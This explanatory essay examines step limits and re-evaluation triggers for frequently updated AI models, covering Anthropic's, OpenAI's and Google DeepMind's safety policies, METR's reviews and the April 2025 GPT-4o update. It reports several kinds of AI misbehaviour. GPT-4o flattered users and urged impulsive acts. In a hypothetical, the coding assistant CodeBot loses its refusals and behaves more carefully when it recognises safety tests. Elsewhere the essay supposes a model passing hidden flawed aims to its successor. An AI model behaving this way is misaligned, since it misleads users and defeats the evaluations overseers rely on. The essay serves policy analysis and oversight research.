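# Step limits for AI models that are updated continuously or keep learning after release

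## What a step limit is, and why it assumes separate generations

A step limit is a cap on how far an AI model may change before its developer must either evaluate it fully again or hold it back. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. A company releases one checkpoint as a product with a name and a number, then releases a better one some months later. When models are released separately like this, a company or a regulator can measure how much more capable the new model is than the last thoroughly tested one, and refuse steps above a certain size.

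Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the idea as "speed limits" in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. Each AI company would state how fast it could safely advance with its existing protections, and would raise the figure as the protections improved. He didn't suggest a number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), has since argued for a shared measure of progress between companies. In the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki asks developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow. Each limit is a fixed level, not a cap on the difference between two models, but the gap between one limit and the next works as a step.

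### The argument for small steps

Suppose researchers have tested model N, watched it in use, and learned which training methods make it refuse dangerous requests. If model N+1 is only slightly more capable, most of the old tests should still be valid and most of the old methods should still work. Model N can also check N+1's output for flaws. For much of its training, N+1 is no more capable than N, so developers can instil good behaviour while N can still evaluate it reliably. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, in which one trustworthy model is the base case and developers repeat a safe step from each model to the next.

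Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, stresses that people need enough time at each stage of development to make the next stage's systems safe, even if AIs do most of the safety research. A cap on the size of a step does not provide that time, because steps of the same size can come faster. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to these figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The time needed for a step of 0.02 therefore dropped from about eleven months to less than seven weeks.

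The usual reply to the argument is that equal percentage steps become ever larger absolute steps. For example, if the first model scores 100 on some scale of capability and each model improves on the last by 10%, the first step adds 10 points and the twentieth adds 61. If the difficulty of overseeing a new model depends on the absolute gap, a rule that held the percentage constant would grow steadily more dangerous even if everyone followed it.

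How much this reply proves depends on how capability is measured, and there is no settled unit. A time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human time that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially. Going from one hour to two adds one hour, while going from sixteen to thirty-two adds sixteen, but the two steps are equal on a logarithmic scale. Scores that work like chess ratings, where a constant gap means constant odds of the better player winning, have risen more or less in a straight line. Neither scale is the true one. Safety depends on whether people and model N can still check the work of N+1. A curve of capability against time doesn't show this, so a rule would have to measure it directly.

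The induction also has a weakness that remains whatever units are used to measure a step. If model N has an undetected flaw in its aims and also helps to train and check N+1, the flaw can pass to the successor. Defenders answer that researchers can examine a suspect model with an older one they trust, and that sabotage would probably leave traces in the model's written reasoning. That is plausible for current systems, but checking with an older model requires someone to have kept it and to know which one it was.

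### A fixed object, a moment of release and a measure

The small-steps argument needs a fixed model to test, a definite release before which to test it, and a way to measure the difference between versions. Ordinary practice supplies the first two. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer trains the model and then stops changing its weights. Evaluators test the frozen model and write a report, and the developer either releases the model or does not. After release, the model learns nothing from its users, even over months of use. Their feedback goes into a later version, which passes through the same stages. The report stays valid because people use the same model that the evaluators tested.

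The freeze is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens at that point. Without it, the evaluators' report would describe a version of the model that no longer exists.

A measure is harder to find. One candidate is effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It captures little of the improvement made after the main training run, which can come from better prompting, fine-tuning (a short further round of training) or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages). Davidson reported that these methods could often improve performance in a given field more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning often uses less than 1% of the original compute, and scaffolding and prompting often need no retraining.

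Pretraining loss has the same problem. Training a modern model has two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, points out that loss reflects only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to Kaplan's figures as reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

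Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and loss is an average per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens and makes its loss look lower. Developers could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to ordinary text. Auditors would catch that trick, but Larsen et al. are less sure about a changed training objective or an odd new way of splitting words, where it may be unclear whether anyone is cheating. They still favour a cap as one part of a wider scheme.

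Researchers can directly compare the outputs of two versions of a model, for example with KL divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities that the two versions assign to each possible next token x, then D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], which is zero when the versions agree exactly and grows as their probabilities become more different. KL divergence doesn't measure how important the difference is, so a model that has only become chattier can show a large divergence, while one that now answers a rare and dangerous question can show almost none on average.

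That last contrast is between capability, what a model can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. Either can change without the other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the word "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, and passing up chances to widen its own access. A model can lose the habit of refusing without learning any new facts, and under a step limit based only on capability, that change would be measured as a step of zero.

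### Four ways the sequence breaks down

Developers commonly change models without changing their names. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Such a change can come from new weights. A provider can also keep the original weights and rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, replace a safety filter, or route requests to a different model. A related practice is the moving alias, a fixed name that a provider reassigns to newer versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive versions since May 2024. Its changelog recorded at least one of these upgrades, so the practice was not wholly silent, but customers who kept using the name got a new model without asking for one. Anthropic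 and Google also document moving aliases.

Models are also commonly fine-tuned after release, often by someone other than the party that evaluated them. Businesses, for example, adapt models to their own documents and tasks. Fine-tuning can change behaviour well beyond the subject of the new training. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened safety training, and a case in which a small collection of web text was enough to turn gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, back into something like a raw text predictor. The same problem arises with robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into physical actions, reports that developers fine-tune these models on new data, adjust them to user feedback and retrain them for new tasks. Each update may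 make a previously safe behaviour unsafe, and the range of situations is too large to retest in full.

Memory can change how an assistant behaves without changing its weights. The assistant can save notes about a user, or search a growing store of documents, and add what it finds to the model's input before it answers. Products with such memory are in wide use. After a year, the assistant may behave quite differently from the one that was tested, even though its weights are identical. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. For a step limit, it is more useful to define continual learning as any learning from experience after release, whether through weights or memory, though it still matters that memory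 is easier to undo.

A model whose weights keep changing is never frozen. The Oxford essay describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and has limited skill at exploiting software flaws. After release, security researchers use it for legitimate work, and it learns their techniques. Other users argue with its refusals, many of them for good reasons, and because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it refuses less and less. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and behave more carefully in response. After six months, the capability and refusal results are both out of date, and repeating the original tests might not reveal this.

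These are thought experiments, so although the essay describes an evaluation as having a "half-life", nobody could measure one for CodeBot. Still, the fine-tuning results make it easy to believe that rewarding a model for pleasing people could erode its refusals, even without an attacker or an exotic mechanism.

Chan argues that constant testing, the obvious remedy, may fail because current evaluations are too expensive to run continuously and a model that keeps learning may adapt to the tests. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which comes to 720,000 new versions a day.

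As of January 2026, according to the Oxford essay, continual learning in this strict sense had not reached the most advanced general models at scale. Documented uses from later in the year are narrow. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reported in June that MVTec, which makes industrial image-analysis software, had added a feature for adapting models to changing production lines. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of recorded maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations, and found that it lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with other methods. A coding assistant whose developer retrains it on data from its users several times a day is closer to CodeBot, though it still changes in separate updates. In large general-purpose models, changing weights during use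 is still mainly a research topic, while the other three kinds of change are routine.

### Fifty updates of 2%

A rule that compares each update only with the version before it can allow a large total increase when updates are frequent. For example, a developer might release an update every week under a limit of 2% per update, on whatever scale of capability the rule uses. If every update reaches the limit, then after 50 updates, or about a year, the model will be at roughly 2.7 times its starting level (1.02^50). A single release with that increase would far exceed the limit.

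The remedy is to measure from a reference checkpoint, the last version that was fully evaluated. The total change since that version is the cumulative drift. If the same developer faced a 10% cap on cumulative drift, four updates of 2% would pass (1.02^4 is about 1.08), but the fifth would bring the total to 10.4%. The developer would then have to evaluate the model fully, after which the new version could become the reference. The model could keep growing, but never to more than 10% beyond a fully evaluated version. The drift bounds suggested in the Oxford essay, which limit a model's distance from its evaluated state, follow this pattern.

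Measures of behaviour add up differently, and sometimes worse. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a statistic for consecutive versions: the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a person. This is a sensible way to find requests to inspect after an update. But suppose each update changes the outcome for 2% of requests. If each update affects a random 2%, 50 updates will affect about 64% of requests at least once; if each affects a different 2%, they will affect every request. Some changes may reverse earlier ones, so the total change could also be small. The statistic is 2% after every update in all these cases, so only a comparison with the reference checkpoint can tell them apart.

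The KL divergence between the first and last versions of a model can exceed the sum of the divergences from each update. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is proportional to the square of the distance between their centres. Fifty equal shifts in the same direction therefore produce 2,500 times the divergence of a single shift, whereas adding up the individual divergences would give only 50 times. Small changes to a language model's probabilities behave in much the same way. A per-update limit that looks strict may permit a large total change, and a rule needs to specify which version it measures from to set a real limit.

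### Four questions for any step limit

Whoever writes such a rule, whether a company, a regulator or a legislature, has to settle four things.

A step limit may measure change in compute, a capability score, the share of answers that differ, or simply a new product name. The choice of unit determines whether the limit covers propensity as well as capability, and whether a new memory or set of standing instructions counts as a change.

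A step limit depends on which version is the reference checkpoint. "The previous model" is clear enough when models come out twice a year, but when they change weekly it may mean last week's update, the last version with a public name, or the last one to undergo full tests. These can be far apart, as the example above shows.

A re-evaluation trigger is the event, amount of change or date that makes a new evaluation due. A trigger based on an amount of change requires someone to keep measuring, while one based on a date applies whether or not anyone has noticed a change. Some rules supplement or replace a trigger. One is a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass before a developer may put a newly trained model to a given use. Another, used in medicine, is a predetermined change control plan, which describes in advance which changes to a device's software its maker may introduce without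 new authorisation.

A developer can see how a model has changed by comparing two checkpoints directly, but outsiders usually see only a name and some answers. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered identifiers with a date or version number, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety evaluation.

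## Anthropic's re-evaluation triggers, from compute multiples to dated reports

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by an AI system. Over eight revisions, Anthropic has replaced a re-evaluation rule based on the size of a step with one based on dates.

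The 2023 version required Anthropic to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Evaluators were to set a warning level at which a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because six is more than four, a model that fell just short of the warning level in one test should not have been able to reach the dangerous level before the next. A company that wanted to test only after every eightfold increase would have needed a buffer of more than eightfold.

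Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the second version of its policy, issued in October 2024. In a review of the policy's first year that same month, it reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently make the predictions the buffer required. The second version required only informal estimates of how further training would affect test results. It kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the calculation that had justified the number.

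### How effective compute works, and what escapes it

Effective compute measures an improvement in performance by how much extra computing power in training would have produced it. Researchers first establish how performance rises with computing power in a baseline series of models. They then test a new model and work out how much computing power the baseline series would have needed to match it. Suppose a new model is trained with twice the computing power of the last one and a better algorithm, and it performs as well as the baseline trend predicts for five times the computing power. Its effective compute has grown fivefold, so a fourfold trigger applies even though the actual computing power has only doubled.

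Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which kept the October 2024 triggers, gives a definition of this type. Anthropic planned to track the figure during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to the dangers it was testing for, including coding and science. It called the method an open research question and left itself free to switch to a similar metric.

The definition covers only a pretrained model's performance, so it leaves out the later gains that Davidson estimated, and these are hard to add in. A search tool may be equivalent to an enormous amount of extra training on questions about last week's news and to none on a logic puzzle, so its value in compute depends on which tasks the evaluators choose. Memory is even harder to convert into compute, because each user's assistant accumulates different notes and there is no single product to test.

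Under Anthropic's October 2024 rule, a full evaluation became due when a model's effective compute had increased fourfold or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other "capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and the policy counts prompting and scaffolding as elicitation methods. Anthropic said it measured these gains in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. The rule would cover an assistant's stored memories only if they counted as an elicitation method, which is a strained reading of the term.

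### From three months to six, and the word "routinely"

Until then, the interval had been three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late and that its teams had used the extra time to improve elicitation. It lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. According to the current policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

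This argument has some merit, because poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and so makes a step look smaller. According to the same review, some of Anthropic's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Still, doubling the interval is a large change to make for a delay of three days, and some useful measurements fit easily within three months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a time-horizon evaluation involves about a thousand runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks. A company could run a check of that size often and do the full evaluation twice a year.

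Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, and only then decide whether to test it in full. If neither of the policy's triggers applied, no further testing was necessary. This suits a continuously updated model better than anything else in the policy's history, because Anthropic would have checked existing models as well as new ones and compared each with the last fully tested version. Fifty small updates would therefore have been counted together.

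The policy was weak on how often Anthropic had to test its models. It said that Anthropic would do so "routinely", and critics objected that the word sets no frequency. If nobody ran the preliminary assessment for four months, a model could have passed the fourfold mark in the first month without triggering a full assessment. The six-month rule limited this problem because it did not depend on a test result, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment at any time. But the compute trigger still depended on how often the company chose to test, which outsiders could not see.

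Passing the fourfold mark did not stop training either. Anthropic could keep training during the tests, which were "ideally" to finish within about a month. The only real cap is in a footnote. If a model tested just below a danger threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than another fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to strengthen its protections, and it would pause the training of comparable or stronger models until the required security was in place.

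### Dated reports since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) completely rewrote the earlier policy. Anthropic had come to think that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It promises to pause or delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor.

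Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, no longer uses a compute multiple and instead commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models and the protections around them as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, plus internal models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. Internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research are always included. The policy states that not every new release comes with a new Risk Report.

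Between these dates, two events require Anthropic to produce an analysis, which need cover only the model concerned. The first is the public release of a model that Anthropic determines to be significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a determination by Anthropic that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, after which it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

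Neither event has a numerical threshold. Anthropic decides what "significantly" means, and it could be a fourfold gain in effective compute, or a larger or smaller one. The 30 days also start only when the company makes its determination, so a model could be in use for some time before then.

Anthropic compares a new model with all those whose risks it has analysed in any public document, including the system cards it issues with new models. If it released a slightly better model each month, each with a system card discussing these risks, every release would become part of the reference for the next, and no single step might ever look significant. If it published nothing about the small updates, the reference would stay the same and the accumulated change would eventually be large enough to count as significant. In this respect the rule is stricter on undocumented updates than on documented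 ones, provided that Anthropic treats an update under an old name as the release of a model, which the policy leaves open.

When a Risk Report describes a protection around a model, such as a filter on dangerous requests, Anthropic must also either keep it as described or record noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. If the company weakened a filter the day after publication, readers might not learn of it for up to six months.

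These triggers govern publication and do not hold a model back. However, Anthropic has since adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research, which Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A rule about speed may follow, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

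### How large a step a calendar interval permits

Unlike a compute multiple, a date triggers a report whatever kind of change has occurred. A report due in August must cover new training, new tools and changes in propensity. The drawback of a date is that the size of the step depends entirely on how fast models are improving.

Time horizons give a rough way to convert a time interval into capability growth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizons of public models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T months. In an earlier update, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months, so the same intervals used to allow much less growth.

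| Time between evaluations | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |

The last row accounts for the gap between the date a report covers and the date it is published. If one report describes the company as it was 30 days before publication, and the next appears six months after the first, the newest full public description can be seven months old. At the recent pace, time horizons would grow almost fourfold in that time.

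Anthropic could keep its steps constant by reporting more often. At the older pace, six months allowed growth of 1.8 times. To hold growth between reports to that amount now, Anthropic would need to report about every 3.1 months. That is close to the interval it gave up in 2024, and its present policy allows reports that often but does not require them.

Over a fixed interval, doubling the speed of progress squares the step. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic supposes a normal year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold, and notes that twice that rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year. A six-month interval would then allow a ninefold step instead of a threefold one. The old fourfold trigger would have adjusted automatically, because it would have been reached every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6.

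*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic's policy treats such a doubling as a danger threshold if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Crossing the threshold calls for stronger protections and can make outside review mandatory, but it does not shorten the interval between reports.

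*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% either way in the 3.6 months would put the six-month step between about 2.9 and 3.6 times. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also notes that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. This can't be determined from METR's public data.

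A trend also smooths over the jumps in capability between releases. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes two Claude models released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve, a 2.4-fold increase. The uncertainty range for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been almost nothing or more than tenfold. Even with reports every three months, both releases could have fallen between two reports. Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks, so they provide little evidence about a model's refusals or aims, which may change faster or slower.

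### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors have also moved away from numerical triggers. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

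OpenAI's April 2025 version uses events as triggers instead. It covers new frontier models before release. It also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier report no longer reasonably applies as a result. Incremental updates count if they bring an unexpected and significant increase in capability. Unlike Anthropic's policy, this addresses small updates directly, but someone has to test an update to discover that its capability has jumped.

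Google DeepMind's February 2025 version promised "regular" evaluation, which is open to the same criticism as "routinely". It also said the company might test more often, or lower its warning levels, if the rate of progress suggested that its safety buffer was no longer adequate. A fixed interval lacks this adjustment, though the company kept it optional. The EU's code of practice sets a six-month interval for updated reports on a developer's most capable models.

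### METR's review of the evidence

A schedule of reports also assumes that each one stays roughly true until the next. But Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even over months. Cotra also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control.

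Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on the small-steps argument. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also notes that this inference could fail if capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the case on METR's behalf in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples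 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

For a step limit, the reason a model is judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. If the model is safe because its aims are good, a somewhat more capable successor trained in the same way may well be safe too. But if it is safe only because it can't yet do serious harm, every gain in capability reduces the safety margin, and a threefold gain in time horizon before the next report is a large one. The review was light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

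METR followed up with much greater access in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, nearly four months after the coverage date, which is slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double.

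Readers could check little of the reasoning. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Version 3.4 requires outside review of a heavily redacted report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests a review.

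## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its answers were geared to pleasing people at the expense of honesty or usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of the company's two accounts, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

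Anthropic's triggers, like its competitors', mostly concern new models or large gains in capability. The April release was an update to an existing model that kept its name, and it was far from the first. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five general updates to it between August 2024 and March 2025. The second account also mentions five major updates, but it is unclear whether April's is one of them. Some of the notes gave users very little information. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that people tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed.

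### A new reward signal

To make an update, OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good answers, then trains it with reinforcement learning. Reward signals score the model's answers on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Teams often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model, which OpenAI evaluates for launch.

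The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

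*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from April, gives the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the diagnosis is tentative. If it is right, testing each change separately could not have found the fault, which is the same problem that many small updates pose, but within a single release.

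### Good test results and uneasy testers

The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a candidate model on fixed sets of questions, and in its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each candidate before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But several were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

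OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but no launch test measured sycophancy or emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and hallucination (stating invented things as fact) were used mainly to track progress. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It launched the update, and later said this was the wrong call.

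The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning those ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the tests.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, or system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many conversations took place before the rollback, even though it was quick.

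### Why a capability limit would have missed it

The gain in capability seems to have been small. The release note mentioned better problem-solving in science and mathematics, but OpenAI published no new benchmark scores. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company considered the improvements difficult to quantify. It had expected a "fairly subtle" update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised nine days before the release began, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Nothing suggests that the update brought an unexpected jump in capability, which would have placed it under the framework. The update would almost certainly have stayed within a limit based on effective compute or capability scores.

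OpenAI published no figure for the change in propensity either, so its size is harder to state. It was large enough that users complained within days and the company withdrew the model.

A defender of capability limits could fairly reply that they exist to prevent catastrophes, and flattery isn't one. The framework's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the small-steps argument needs the new model to keep the old one's good behaviour as well as its limitations, and here a routine change to the rewards was enough to make that behaviour worse. Honesty and refusals also depend on training, so they could change in the same way.

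A limit on behaviour would have needed a specific test for sycophancy to catch the fault. OpenAI's existing measurements of behaviour looked good. A general measure such as KL divergence might have registered a change, but it would not have separated the sycophancy from the shift in tone that the testers had noticed.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before its general release.

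The promise to announce small updates is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has largely kept it. In January 2026, for example, it announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, and in March an update to make GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teaser-style phrases. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notes, has an entry for 29 October about making GPT-6 less flattering. That update applied to the Free and Go plans but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans, so a user who knows only the name "GPT-6" can't tell whether their model changed.

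The notes mostly omit known limitations. They list some for a voice update in June 2025, but none for these small 2026 updates. The notes were also late to report one change. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at two of its settings, and accidentally reduced it at a third. The first entry to mention this is dated 4 February, 25 days later. OpenAI describes thinking time as a balance between speed and the quality of answers, so the reductions may have lowered the model's capability.

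Outsiders can't easily tell whether bad behaviour now blocks launches, because a cancelled update has no release note. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release, when automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. The monitoring worked quickly, but users had already received the model.

The Preparedness Framework predates the promise, and all its tracked categories are capabilities. It mentions propensity in two areas marked for further research, both about models that undermine tests or safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said that the company would revise the framework and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

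A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It says that releasing an updated model may trigger a lighter evaluation. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, but will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed. A change like April's would fit that exemption. A serious incident could still lead to a new report, but only after the harm had occurred. Under the framework, OpenAI addresses harmful manipulation, the category closest to sycophancy, mainly by monitoring models after release.

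There is little public sign of the opt-in alpha phase. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September and October 2026 describe opt-in previews of features, and Releasebot's copy records an opt-in preview of a specialised life-sciences model, which administrators at business customers could switch on. Neither shows an opt-in preview of an ordinary update to ChatGPT's models. However, OpenAI promised an alpha phase only for "some cases", and the notes might not mention a small trial.

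### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting changes in a model's behaviour before its release. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast. An automated audit also looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After the release, the researchers check the forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations.

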